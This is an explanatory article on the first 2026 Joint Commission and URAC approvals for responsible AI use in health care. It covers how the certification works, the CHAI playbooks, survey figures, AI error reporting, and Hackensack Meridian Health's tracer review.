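# The first Joint Commission and URAC approvals for responsible use of AI in health care

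## Accreditation, certification and AI in American health care

In the summer of 2026, two private American accreditors approved the first organizations under new programs for the responsible use of artificial intelligence (AI) in health care. The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of American hospitals, certified Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey network with 18 hospitals and hundreds of other care sites. URAC, which accredits pharmacies, health plans and other health care companies, accredited the firms Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx. Both programs are voluntary and cover how an organization chooses, introduces and monitors its AI tools.

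Hackensack Meridian Health announced its certification on July 29, 2026. The trade press, including Healthcare Dive, reported it on August 4, which is why many accounts date the event to August. URAC announced its three accreditations on August 3, and Pennic (2026) reported them two days later in *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*.

### The three bodies

The Joint Commission is an independent nonprofit founded in 1951. It says it reaches more than 23,000 health care organizations and programs across the United States (Joint Commission, 2025). Hospitals have a practical reason to deal with it because federal authorities accept its accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets Medicare's conditions, an arrangement called deemed status. Its new AI program is called the Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH) certification.

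URAC, an independent accreditor in Washington, works mostly outside the hospital. Its programs cover pharmacies, telehealth, health plans and patient care management, and many of its clients are companies that patients don't realize they are dealing with. Its first three AI accreditations fit that pattern. According to URAC, one company uses AI in pharmacy operations, another uses it to connect patients with care programs, and the third uses it in dispute-resolution casework. URAC's AI program has separate pathways for organizations that use AI and those that develop it.

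The third body, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), is a nonprofit founded by clinicians that writes guidance. By June 2025 it had 3,000 member organizations, including academic medical centers, rural health systems, patient advocates, technology companies and start-ups. Some of the companies that sell AI to hospitals therefore belong to the coalition that advises hospitals on using it. That month CHAI and the Joint Commission announced that they would jointly produce guidance, practical "playbooks" and a certification program.

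The guidance came out in September 2025. CHAI released its governance playbooks in late May 2026, after workshops and rounds of comment with more than 100 health care organizations. The Joint Commission launched the certification about a week later. Healthcare Dive reports that the Joint Commission used the playbooks to develop the certification, so given the dates, it must have worked from drafts.

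### How a private accreditor works

An accreditor begins by writing standards, usually after consulting the organizations that will have to meet them. For its AI certification, the Joint Commission ran a field review that asked health care organizations how much work the draft requirements would create. In Healthcare Dive's *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (2026), William Walders, the commission's chief digital and information officer, gave an example of what changed. The drafters had considered prescribing who should sit on a hospital's AI committee, but they dropped the idea because the chief operating officer of a small rural hospital may also fix the boiler.

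An organization then applies and pays a fee, which for the AI certification depends on its type and size. Reviewers compare its practices with the standards, the accreditor decides, and the approval lapses after a fixed period unless the organization repeats the process. The Joint Commission generally reviews accredited hospitals every three years and certified programs more often. According to its *Certification Fact Sheet*, a general description that does not list the AI program, one or two reviewers conduct the review and certification lasts two years. After the first year, the organization joins a conference call, attests that it still complies and discusses its improvement work. The accreditor therefore relies on the organization's own reports for most of the two years.

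The reviewers' main method is the tracer. In an ordinary hospital survey, surveyors select actual patients, often from high-risk areas, and follow each one's care through the hospital, according to the Joint Commission's *Tracer Methodology Fact Sheet*. They look for problems within each step and at handovers between steps, where one department assumes that another has done something. In the AI review, they trace a piece of software instead of a patient. Joel Klein, Hackensack Meridian's chief digital and information officer, told Digital Health Insights that the reviewer picks a tool from the organization's inventory, asks for every document connected with it, and then talks to the people who use it (*Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification*, 2026).

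A tracer is harder to satisfy than a request for paperwork, since a nurse's account of how she uses a tool has to match the written policy. But a tracer covers only a sample, so a reviewer who follows one tool learns a good deal about that tool and has to infer the rest. If the reviewer picks from the hospital's own inventory, any tool the hospital forgot to list will be missed.

Accreditors use the terms "accreditation" and "certification" differently. The Joint Commission accredits whole organizations, such as hospitals or laboratories, and certifies programs or services within or associated with them, so an accredited medical center might have a certified diabetes program. The AI certification fits this definition somewhat loosely, because a health system's use of AI extends across nearly every department. Most Joint Commission certifications are open only to organizations that already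 hold its accreditation, but MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification* (2026) reports that the AI certification is an exception. URAC calls its AI approval an accreditation, but the difference in terms does not mean that its three accredited companies met a stricter standard.

### Approving an organization and approving a product

Neither accreditation nor certification means that someone has approved a piece of software. The difference matters a great deal for what patients can learn from the summer's announcements, as the example of a CT scanner shows.

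Suppose a hospital buys a scanner with built-in software that marks suspected bleeding in the brain. The manufacturer has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of medical devices, before it may sell the software for that purpose. The FDA reviews the product and its intended use, and its decision applies to every hospital that buys the scanner. The Joint Commission reviews the hospital, asking who decided to buy the software and on what evidence, who monitors its results, and who has the authority to switch it off. The answers differ between hospitals even when they use identical machines.

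Approval of a hospital's procedures and approval of an algorithm do not guarantee each other. A hospital with excellent procedures may still use a mediocre algorithm, perhaps because nothing better is on the market, and a hospital with a very good algorithm may not have checked its error rate since installation. The Joint Commission's certification addresses procedures, with standards in five areas, from governance to staff training. It does not validate individual AI products or tools, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

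AI governance, the subject of the review, consists of the policies, people and procedures an organization uses to choose, approve, monitor and withdraw AI tools. For the CT scanner, it would include a committee that approves the purchase, an entry in a register of AI products, a named person who receives complaints from radiologists, and a rule for when to turn the software off.

Governance includes local validation, which means testing a tool on the patients and data of the organization that will use it. The hospital might run the bleeding detector on a few hundred of its own past scans and compare the marks with its radiologists' final conclusions. This testing is worthwhile even after the FDA has cleared the product, because the hospital's patients may be older than those in the manufacturer's study, or its technicians may set up the scans differently. Christopher Wald, who chaired the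 informatics commission of the American College of Radiology, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Radiologists look to vet AI tools*, "Even FDA-cleared products must be tested locally."

An AI tool that works well when installed can later drift, meaning that its performance changes because patients, data or the software have changed. The hospital might open a trauma unit and begin to see different injuries, or the vendor might send an update. The software keeps marking scans without warning that its performance has changed, so the hospital finds out only if someone keeps comparing the marks with the eventual diagnoses.

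All of this assumes that the hospital has decided the scanner belongs under AI governance. Walders told Healthcare Dive that people had asked him whether the AI in the laundry's washing machines needed to go through the process. "It's up to you," he answered, though he said he would leave out the washing machine and probably include the CT scanner, because his test was whether the device bears on a clinical decision. Leaving out the laundry is sensible, but other cases are harder, such as software that ranks discharged patients for follow-up phone calls. It diagnoses nothing, yet it affects who gets a nurse's attention. The Joint Commission lets the applicant decide, which keeps the program workable for a small clinic but also leaves the applicant to determine much of what its governance will cover.

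The American College of Radiology was reviewing AI at the level of the organization before the Joint Commission and URAC, through a recognition program for radiology facilities that it started in 2024. Becker's Hospital Review listed the program's requirements: an AI governance group, an inventory of algorithms, written use cases and training procedures, and monitoring of how the algorithms perform. On December 2, 2026, the college followed this program with an accreditation for radiology facilities that use AI, which will begin with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). The summer approvals were new in their breadth, because the Joint Commission's certification covers a whole hospital system and URAC's accreditation is open to companies that do no imaging.

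### Why the programs appeared in 2026

When the Joint Commission launched its certification, its president, Jonathan Perlin, said that more than 80% of physicians were using AI professionally. Healthcare Dive also reported that just 27% of clinicians say they know how their organizations are handling AI governance. Use has probably run well ahead of oversight, as the two figures together suggest, but each measures something narrower than the usual wording implies.

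The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 physicians between January 15 and February 2, 2026 ("augmented intelligence" is the association's preferred name for AI). The association showed them a list of 17 uses of AI and asked which, if any, "do you currently incorporate into your practice?" Of the 1,342 who answered, 72% chose at least one use. Another 9% were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The association added the two groups to reach 81%, which it labels "any awareness or use."

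The share of surveyed physicians who use AI rose from 38% in 2023 to 72% in 2026, slightly less than double. The American Medical Association reported in a press release that 81% "use AI in their practices," more than double the 2023 figure, but the 81% includes physicians who were unsure, a category the 2023 survey did not have. Even the comparison between 38% and 72% is rough, because the association lengthened its list of uses over the period and began counting partly completed questionnaires in 2026, but the rise is still very large for three years.

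The physicians' most common use of AI, at 39%, was summarizing medical research and standards of care. Another 30% used it to draft discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes, and 28% used it for billing codes and visit notes. Only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. The FDA never reviews much of this software, because tools for paperwork generally fall outside the legal definition of a medical device. After the vendor supplies a program that drafts discharge instructions, the employer's own checks may be the only ones made before it affects patients. This seems a better argument for reviewing governance than the overall percentage of physicians using AI.

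The 27% comes from Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026). Wolters Kluwer publishes UpToDate, a reference work for clinicians, so it has a commercial interest in which AI tools they trust. The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses for the company from March 11 to 14, 2026, recruiting them through online panels. Ipsos asked them, "Does your organization have a published policy for the authorized use of GenAI?" (GenAI is generative AI, which produces text or images.) Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports that 27% said yes, 44% said no and 29% did not know. Among nurses, 36% said yes, compared with 21% of doctors. A year earlier, 21% of all respondents had said yes.

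Ipsos asked whether a policy exists for one type of AI, not whether clinicians knew how their employer governs AI. The looser reading began in Wolters Kluwer's own report and spread to the trade press, although TechTarget kept to what the question had asked. The 44% who said no may work in places that have no such policy or in places that have one they never heard about, and the survey cannot distinguish the two. A hospital could also have a committee that vets every diagnostic algorithm and still have published nothing on chatbots.

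In a follow-up question in the same survey, 51% of the clinicians who knew of a policy were aware that it listed approved and unapproved tools, and only 35% knew of guidelines for checking whether a tool's output was accurate. That 35% is fewer than one in ten of all the clinicians surveyed. The percentages are imprecise because they are based on only roughly 96 people. Still, if most of the people who use these tools cannot point to a rule for checking them, a reviewer could discover this by asking staff on the wards.

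Healthcare Dive reported that federal rules on AI in health care were lagging and that private groups were hurrying to set standards. Walders said the Joint Commission felt obliged to fill "a bit of a gap" where AI affects safety and quality.

Physicians also wanted assurance, but about individual AI tools. In the American Medical Association survey, 88% said that when deciding whether to adopt a tool, it was important that a trusted entity had validated its safety and efficacy and that someone monitored it over time. The Joint Commission checks whether a hospital has a way to do this, but does not validate or monitor any tool itself.

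## What the Joint Commission's AI certification requires

The standards for the Joint Commission's AI certification, launched in June 2026, cover five areas: governance; effective data management; risk and bias reduction; monitoring, evaluation and validation; and transparency, education and training. The announcement, as MedWrench published it, lists these areas but not the individual requirements within them. The best guide to what a hospital probably has to do is the material that came before the certification and what Joint Commission officials have said since.

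### From partnership to certification

The Joint Commission began collecting views in September 2024, when it hosted a meeting of groups from across the health care industry. It then surveyed its accredited hospitals about what guidance would help them. Its staff also read existing frameworks, including the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk management framework. CHAI had spent about three years on similar work with health systems, technology companies and patient groups, according to *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, the guidance it later wrote with the Joint Commission.

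They announced their partnership on June 11, 2025. The Joint Commission described it as a private-sector effort to spread good practice to more than 80% of the country's health care organizations and programs. Adoption is voluntary, so that figure describes only the potential audience.

The guidance followed on September 17, 2025, according to the law firm Katten's summary, *New Joint Commission Guidance On The Use Of Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare*. The guidance is eight pages long and has seven elements, each with a short set of recommendations and a rationale. Its drafters called it "initial" and "high-level" and left the practical detail to CHAI's playbooks.

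The playbooks came out on May 27, 2026. CHAI (2026) described them as a set of baseline controls (the specific procedures and safeguards every organization should have) and a framework for achieving the coming certification. According to CHAI's *Cross-Cutting Work Groups* page, the series has eight topics because CHAI started with four domains (policy, structures, resources and processes) and split the last into five.

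The Joint Commission launched the certification at the start of June. Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, called it and the playbooks "tightly aligned," and Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* describes the playbooks as the framework for getting certified. They are a sensible place for a hospital to start preparing for review, although reviewers judge it against the Joint Commission's own standards.

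### What the guidance asks of hospitals

In their 2025 guidance, Joint Commission and CHAI define health AI tools to include diagnostic software and programs for scheduling, billing codes, care coordination and prior authorization (an insurer's advance approval of a treatment). Software that ranks discharged patients for follow-up calls would also fall within this definition.

A hospital should have a formal structure for overseeing AI, led by someone with suitable technical expertise, ideally in AI. An existing group can do this work, which includes writing the policies and following each tool from selection onward. The hospital must also have a way to keep its board informed about where it uses AI, what the results are and what may have gone wrong.

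The privacy and transparency element includes telling patients when AI directly affects their care and how the hospital may use their data, but only "when appropriate." Hospitals need patients' consent only "where and when relevant." The hospital therefore decides, for example, whether to tell a patient that software drafted her discharge instructions.

The recommendations on data security are the most concrete. Hospitals should encrypt patient data in storage and in transit, audit the logs of who has opened it, scan regularly for vulnerabilities, and have a plan for breaches. They should also set limits in their data-use agreements, the contracts under which outside companies receive data.

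These contracts matter because the rules for protected health information in HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, no longer apply to a dataset once a hospital has removed identifying details by one of two approved methods. A vendor might then want to use the data to train a new product. State law may still restrict the vendor, but much depends on the contract. Joint Commission and CHAI recommend that the agreement list the permitted uses and forbid all others, limit the data released to the minimum needed, and prohibit anyone from re-identifying patients. They also recommend that the hospital hold the vendor to the hospital's own security requirements and keep a right to audit, with penalties. They suggest that the hospital consider settling who may make money from the data and who has rights to information on how the tool performed locally. Without a clause on performance information,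 a hospital might not know whether it may tell others that a product did badly.

Quality monitoring starts before the purchase, when the hospital should ask the vendor how it tested the tool and whether it will validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. After installation, the hospital should base the amount of checking on how close the tool is to decisions about care and what could go wrong if it performs poorly. A program that marks bleeding on CT scans would get more frequent checks than one that suggests billing codes. Recommended monitoring includes comparing outputs with known answers, looking at outcomes, building a dashboard and reporting persistent errors to hospital leaders and the vendor. The tool may need an extra check after a software update.

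The Joint Commission and CHAI don't set how often hospitals should run these checks or what error rate should make them stop using a tool. They also allow the vendor to provide the monitoring, which helps hospitals that have no data scientists but can leave a company reporting on its own product.

To assess risk and bias, hospitals should ask vendors about a tool's known limitations and which populations they tested it on. Hospitals can collect the answers with a model card, a standard summary of a model's intended use, testing and risks. They should then check for bias on local data, alone or with the vendor. In the guidance's example, a tool developed mainly on younger, healthy patients performs worse on older ones.

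An overall error rate can hide that sort of problem. Suppose a hospital checks its bleeding detector against 100 confirmed bleeds, 90 of them in patients under 75. The software misses 4 of those 90 and 4 of the 10 in older patients. That is 8% of all the bleeds, which might look tolerable, but 40% of those in older patients. With only ten older patients, the 40% figure is very uncertain, and a small hospital might need years to collect enough cases to be confident. The drafters seem to have known how hard it is to check for bias this way, because the element on bias uses the phrase "when possible" three times.

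Under the training element, the hospital should, at a minimum, define and document how users will receive information about each tool and training suited to their role. Staff should know where to find the AI policies. Hospitals can also consider general education for everyone in how AI works, but this is not part of the minimum.

### How the elements became playbooks and standards

The Joint Commission and CHAI divided the same subject in three ways over nine months. The table matches these divisions by topic, so some topics appear more than once.

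| Element of the guidance (September 2025) | Examples of what hospitals should do | CHAI playbook topics (May 2026) | Certification area (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI policies and governance structures | Put a qualified person in charge; report to the board | AI policy; organizational structures; organizational resources | Governance |
| Patient privacy and transparency | Tell patients when AI directly affects their care | Responsible data management and use; education, training and feedback | Effective data management; transparency, education and training |
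| Data security and data use protections | Encrypt data; limit its use by contract | Responsible data management and use; third party management | Effective data management |
| Ongoing quality monitoring | Check tools in proportion to their risk | Responsible AI lifecycle management and use; third party management | Monitoring, evaluation and validation |
| Voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety events | Share events with an independent body | Partial match: incident reporting under lifecycle management, and under education, training and feedback | No area of its own; monitoring is the closest |
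| Risk and bias assessment | Question the vendor; check local data for bias | Risk and impact assessments; third party management | Risk and bias reduction |
| Education and training | Train users for their role and the tool | Education, training and feedback | Transparency, education and training |

The playbooks add several things that are not in the guidance. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a presentation to a New York network of health centers, lists first steps for each topic, starting with an inventory of the AI tools already in use. Joint Commission and CHAI did not mention an inventory in 2025, although monitoring tools probably requires one. CHAI also tells health centers to budget for governance, set conditions for withdrawing a tool, and negotiate contracts that let them audit a vendor and end the contract.

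The documents don't quite agree on training. CHAI's presentation lists training for the particular use of a tool as a "must have," but role-specific training and general AI literacy as "nice to have." The guidance had treated role-specific training as part of the minimum. William Walders, the Joint Commission's digital chief, told Healthcare Dive that the certification includes both kinds, so a clinic that relied on the presentation alone might prepare too little.

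CHAI has also turned the general advice about risk into a patient safety tool, in which an organization rates 11 factors as low, medium or high. The factors include the consequences of failure, the vulnerability of the patients, and the time available to intervene if the output is wrong.

CHAI's worked example is a chatbot that books primary care appointments. CHAI rates scheduling as medium on distance from the patient, because a booking affects access to care but isn't care itself. A vendor that discloses nothing about its training data would get a high-risk rating on data transparency. Human oversight is harder to score. A tool is low risk if a relevant expert always reviews the output before anyone acts on it, and medium if the review is optional. In the example, a person confirms the appointment after the chatbot schedules it, which one clinic could reasonably rate as low risk and another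 as medium.

At a conference in November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, chief executive of the patient safety nonprofit ECRI, raised a deeper problem with giving credit for human review, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). A hospital can require a clinician to look at every X-ray that AI has interpreted, but a brief glance doesn't show how often clinicians catch serious errors. Schabacker wanted hospitals to specify what the reviewer should check and then audit whether the check works. A hospital that accepted the low rating without question would skip that audit where it most trusted its staff.

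### Reporting AI errors outside the hospital

One element of the 2025 guidance covers sharing AI safety events with an independent organization that can warn other hospitals. Reports would be voluntary and "blinded," so others could learn about an event without knowing which hospital it came from. Joint Commission and CHAI argued that a voluntary system would spread knowledge without the burden of regulation, which they feared could hold back useful AI.

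They suggested several reporting channels. One was the Joint Commission's sentinel-event process, which deals with events that cause death or serious harm. Hospitals could also report to patient safety organizations, which are federally listed bodies that collect safety reports in confidence, or to a registry that CHAI was planning. If the tool is a regulated device, hospitals should also use the FDA's channels.

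None of the certification's five areas explicitly covers this kind of reporting. In CHAI's presentation, the playbook on managing tools over their lifetime includes an AI incident reporting process, and the training playbook includes a channel for staff concerns and a template for "closing the feedback loop" on incidents. A hospital could use all of these entirely internally. According to Healthcare Dive's report on the playbooks, CHAI's registry gives companies access to model cards. A buyer can learn from a model card what the developer knows about a tool's risks, but the card doesn't replace an account of what went wrong at another hospital.

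The Joint Commission appears, from public evidence, to have narrowed the reporting element to internal incident reporting. Its launch announcement does not mention outside reporting, and neither did Ken Grubbs, who runs its accreditation and certification operations, when Healthcare Dive asked what hospitals need to do. The Joint Commission may still require outside reporting under monitoring.

That would be a loss, particularly for small hospitals. In the invented example of the bleeding detector, one hospital had ten older patients with bleeds, too few to learn much from. Fifty hospitals using the same software might together have 500.

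ECRI runs a reporting channel roughly like the one the guidance described. Its Problem Reporting Network has taken confidential reports about medical devices, free of charge, since 1972, and added a pathway for AI errors in August 2026. Hospital staff can report a wrong output or unsafe behavior even if someone caught it before it reached a patient. ECRI says its clinicians and engineers investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a hazard, ECRI notifies manufacturers, health care providers and regulators and recommends ways to reduce the risk.

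To support its appeal for reports, ECRI published a survey of 124 people, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is too small and specialized to give a national error rate. The share who were unsure is more useful, because most respondents are responsible for knowing about such errors.

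Other evidence suggests that many errors go unnoticed. The AI tools that ECRI's respondents encountered most often were ambient scribes, which listen to a medical visit and draft the clinical note. Raj Ratwani, who directs a research center on human factors at MedStar Health, said its evaluations of AI scribes found multiple errors in each patient encounter, including omissions of critical information. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) reports that Ratwani called the number of errors and potential safety problems with new AI technologies "staggering." If errors are that common in tests, any voluntary network will receive reports of only a small and probably unrepresentative fraction of them. Those reports can still reveal a new type of failure but cannot establish how often it happens.

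Schabacker said ECRI had begun receiving reports about AI by mid-November 2026. ECRI also had an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI-enabled devices in everyday use, and was looking for hospitals to take part. Health Data Management notes that Schabacker gave no timetable. The FDA project concerns medical devices, so it would probably leave out much of the paperwork software that physicians use most, but the reporting network also accepts reports about those tools.

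### What is known about the standards, the fee and the review

A few of the certification's requirements are known. Tonoc Bonilla (2026), an attorney at the health care law firm HortySpringer, writes that the standards address whether an organization has a written, organization-wide AI policy. The policy must define which tools are subject to governance, state permitted and prohibited uses, and fit with existing policies. The standards also address how the organization protects patient data from theft and unauthorized access, and how it trains staff on the AI tools in use. DHInsights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) adds that reviewers may look for a solid plan to find and reduce bias and for support of patient consent and education.

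Grubbs also told Healthcare Dive that organizations need "some type of registry" of the AI products they use and have to track changes to those products. The certification therefore seems to require an inventory, which was absent from the 2025 guidance.

Neither the Joint Commission's launch announcement nor the trade coverage of it gives a price or says how long the certification lasts. A two-year term would match the Joint Commission's usual practice for certified programs. Its certifications for the care of particular diseases also require programs to submit data regularly. A similar rule for AI would give the Joint Commission some information about how tools perform between reviews, but it has not announced one.

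Healthcare Innovation describes the certification as a program for hospitals, critical access hospitals (small, mostly rural ones) and health systems, but Fierce Healthcare reports that any health care organization may apply. The broader account fits better with Walders's remarks to Healthcare Dive, in which the test case was a clinic.

The Joint Commission's certification for the responsible use of health data shows how it has examined a subject similar to AI, though the AI review may follow a different plan. The Joint Commission announced that program in December 2023, set January 1, 2024 as the opening date for applications (Joint Commission, 2023), and has certified hospitals under it since 2024. The program covers secondary use, which is the use of patient records for purposes beyond the patient's own care, such as research or algorithm development. The AI guidance recommends that hospitals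 consider adopting the program's framework.

The Joint Commission's *Responsible Use of Health Data Certification Review Process Guide* (2025) describes a one-day video review by a single reviewer, from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. The organization gets 30 days' notice of its first review and seven business days' notice of later ones. It prepares its policies, an organizational chart, minutes from a patient advisory council or similar group, and slides on security monitoring. The reviewer spends three and a quarter hours discussing policies and processes with staff, half an hour on how the organization improves its performance, and half an hour on staff qualifications, which includes examining at least three personnel files.

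Algorithm validation is one of six topics in the long morning session, so it would get a little over half an hour if the reviewer divided the time equally. The reviewer checks that the organization has a process for testing algorithms, documents accuracy thresholds, and tests for discrimination on socioeconomic grounds. The guide does not specify how accurate an algorithm should be, and the agenda includes no time for the reviewer to repeat a test.

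In a health system, the reviewer samples some of the hospitals if they handle the data themselves, but none if the head office does everything. This makes sense for data policies, which a head office can enforce through a single contract. It would work less well for AI, because the same software can perform differently in two hospitals under the same management.

### Flexibility for small clinics

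Grubbs told Healthcare Dive that the Joint Commission had tried to include the principles of safe use without being "too prescriptive" about how an organization applies them. Walders said the drafters tested the standards by picturing a clinic in Oklahoma that was getting an AI ultrasound machine because it needed ultrasound. The clinic could not comply if the standards required seven people with seven kinds of expertise to vet the machine, so the drafters gave up on prescribing who sits on an AI committee.

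In its presentation to community health centers, CHAI lists difficulties they face, including limited data infrastructure, small compliance teams, a weak bargaining position with vendors, and "diverse, underserved populations at higher risk of AI bias." The clinics least able to check their AI tools may therefore have the patients who most need those checks. Certification would not help these patients if it excluded their clinics, and would help them very little if it required almost nothing of those clinics.

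Dropping the committee rule probably did little harm, because one competent person who asks the vendor hard questions can protect patients better than seven who only sign a form. Letting applicants decide which tools to govern is riskier. A hospital that narrowly applied Walders's test, whether a tool bears on a clinical decision, could exclude its ambient scribes on the grounds that they only record what happened. But a note that omits a drug allergy can harm the patient at the next visit, just as a misread scan can. The 2025 guidance explicitly covers clinical documentation, so a hospital could avoid this mistake by using the guidance's definition in its written policy.

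Performance thresholds raise the same problem. In CHAI's announcement, Taylor Rhodes, who directs the responsible AI program at Mercy Health, praised the playbooks for letting each organization adapt governance to its own "risk tolerance." Jonathan Perlin, the Joint Commission's president, described the 2025 guidance as a way for organizations "to self-govern with AI," DHInsights reported. Suppose one hospital withdraws a bleeding detector when it misses 5% of bleeds, and another waits until it misses 15%. Both could have a policy, a responsible committee and complete monitoring records, and both could pass unless the standards set a minimum or the reviewer questions the second hospital's choice.

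Some variation in thresholds between hospitals is defensible. A rural hospital with no radiologist on duty at night may be better off with a mediocre detector than with none, while a teaching hospital has less reason to accept one. A single national threshold would ignore that difference, but the Joint Commission could still require each applicant to write down its threshold, justify it for its own patients and show what happened when a tool crossed it.

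Such evidence would also help distinguish working governance from governance that exists only on paper. According to CHAI's presentation, fewer than 30% of health systems have a formal AI governance framework, whereas the American Hospital Association reports that most have some form of AI governance. Both could be true if many hospitals have arrangements that fall short of a formal framework. AHA's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) adds that many could do more to block bad decisions. A reviewer could ask a hospital to name a tool it switched off or refused to buy, and the person who made that decision.

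The Oklahoma clinic could answer questions like these without a large committee. It would need to say who can decide to stop using the ultrasound software, what would prompt that person to act, and when someone last checked its results. The clinic might see too few patients to measure the software's error rate, but CHAI suggests that small organizations explore shared services with their peers. Several clinics with the same machine could pool their cases to check it.

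## How Hackensack Meridian Health was certified

Hackensack Meridian Health was a much larger applicant than the clinic in Oklahoma, with 18 hospitals and more than 500 care locations across New Jersey, including surgery centers, urgent care centers, home health services and physicians' offices. In early 2024 it had more than 35,000 staff and 7,000 physicians, according to The Joint Commission's *Four Hackensack Meridian Health Hospitals First in Nation* (2024). A network of that size can afford committees and lawyers for AI, but it also has many more places where someone could start using an AI tool without telling them.

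### The AI tools the network uses

The network's AI projects vary widely in how much harm an error could do. Healthcare Dive mentions chatbot assistants on providers' websites, a pilot of predictive software meant to improve the move into hospice care, and models that detect heart disease. Hackensack Meridian Health's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Transform Health Care* also lists early detection of bladder tumors, virtual primary care, a robotic system for treating an enlarged prostate, and screening for anxiety and cognitive disease from the sound of a patient's voice. The network calls all of these "initiatives" without separating research projects from tools in routine use, so it is hard to tell how many it has to monitor day to day.

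Errors in the hospice pilot could do more harm than a chatbot giving the wrong office hours. The pilot aims to identify earlier the patients who may benefit from care for serious illness or at the end of life. If the software misses such a patient, she may spend her last weeks in treatment she would not have chosen. A wrong flag might lead a doctor to talk about dying with someone who has years to live. The harm from a wrong flag depends largely on who sees it and what that person has to check before speaking to the family, so limiting it is a matter of governance as much as of the software's accuracy.

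Much of the network's AI is built into software it already owns. In Digital Health Insights' *Four questions Hackensack Meridian asks before buying any AI tool* (2026), Joel Klein, the network's digital chief, named Epic (which makes electronic health records), Workday, Google and ServiceNow among its large suppliers. He prefers to use what the network has already paid for. Buying every product that was slightly better, he said, would produce a "jumbled garage sale of stuff that's all duct taped together," with each vendor updating on its own schedule and some closing or quadrupling their prices after a takeover. He makes exceptions for "bridge vendors," small companies whose products fill a gap until a large supplier has its own version.

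Fewer suppliers mean fewer contracts and updates to track, so Klein's preference probably helps safety as well as the budget. But AI inside an existing platform is easier to overlook than a separate purchase, since a new feature may arrive in a routine update with no new contract to prompt a review. Bridge products also create extra work, because the replacement needs its own evaluation even if it does the same job.

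Under Kash Patel, Klein's predecessor, the network also worked with Google to develop algorithms for safety events, early treatment of delirium, capacity planning and palliative care, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How Hackensack Meridian is building equity into its AI*. An organization that develops a tool has a stake in its success, so it is more important that someone outside the project can reject the tool.

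### Governance before the review

Lauren Koniaris, the network's chief medical informatics officer, told Healthcare Dive that its framework for responsible AI had been in use for four years, which would put its start in about 2022. Earlier coverage is consistent with a long history but does not confirm the date. Patel described a committee of data scientists, bioethicists, physicians and lawyers that put projects through "gate reviews," where a project needs approval to continue. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hackensack forms committee to guide strategic AI integration*, its members asked whether an idea was feasible, safe and equitable, and whether staff could act on the result. By 2024 the network's chief executive was writing in Healthcare Executive about the need for the right governance mechanisms. The network clearly did not create its procedures for the Joint Commission's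 program.

A steering committee, a clinical advisory group, and a working group on AI and automation now manage Hackensack Meridian Health's AI. The network says that every proposed use, whether a vendor or its own staff developed it, must go through a structured evaluation of its clinical impact, risk to patients, privacy, and fit with the network's priorities. The framework also covers "intelligent process automation," software that handles routine office work, so on paper it governs more than the clinical tools that William Walders would include.

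The network names ten areas whose experts help lead the program, including data science, clinical documentation, enterprise risk, legal, finance and network growth, but not nursing or patient safety. The list may be incomplete, and the clinical advisory group presumably includes people who treat patients. The network has not published which of the three bodies can refuse a tool or switch one off, or how often any of them has done so, though this would be more useful to know than the list of areas.

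Koniaris also said that the network weighs every potential tool against "seven governance pillars" before it reaches a clinical setting. The network does not list the pillars on its governance page or in its certification announcement, and no public list seems to exist. In Becker's Hospital Review's *From AI optimism to outcomes*, it described six "areas of focus," starting with disease detection, but those are fields in which it wants to use AI, not criteria for judging tools. The 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI has seven elements, but this may be a coincidence because, by Koniaris's account, the network's framework is about three years older. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose work the network says it draws on, also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, but it is unclear whether the pillars come from either source.

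The network has published more about how it chooses products. In *An early pipeline framework for assessing vendor AI solutions*, Binkley, Bouslov and colleagues (2025) proposed four things to examine before a health system commits to a vendor. The product should fit the organization's strategy and have an executive sponsor, and staff should assess its impact and value as well as its risks. The network's AI governance staff helped write the paper, and the network presents the framework as an example of its approach. According to *Early ROI-Focused Framework for Vendor AI in Healthcare*, a summary of the paper, results from earlier deployments can inform later decisions.

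The paper's full title ends with "to support return on investment," and only one of its four parts is explicitly about risk. Still, the business questions have some value for safety. If no executive sponsors a tool, there may be nobody to pay for monitoring it in the third year, and a tool that solves no real problem exposes patients to errors without any benefit. Klein's questions for vendors also mix business and safety. He asks whether the network needs the product, whether it already owns something that does the job, whether it can implement the product responsibly, and whether the product will last.

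### The tracer review

Klein told Digital Health Insights that the Joint Commission's method was "exactly the same as a hospital survey." The requests began after the reviewer picked a tool from the network's inventory.

The reviewer asked to see a vendor contract and chose one with one of the network's biggest corporate partners. Klein said it was very long, complicated and extensively negotiated. He thought it a good choice because it showed how the network handled a partnership "on the complex end of the spectrum." Such a contract can show whether the network secured the limits on data use and the audit rights that the 2025 guidance recommends. It is less informative about ordinary purchases, because lawyers give their closest attention to the largest deals. Weaknesses are more likely in a small department's subscription or in a feature that came with an update, so a reviewer with time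 for two contracts would learn more if the second were for a small purchase.

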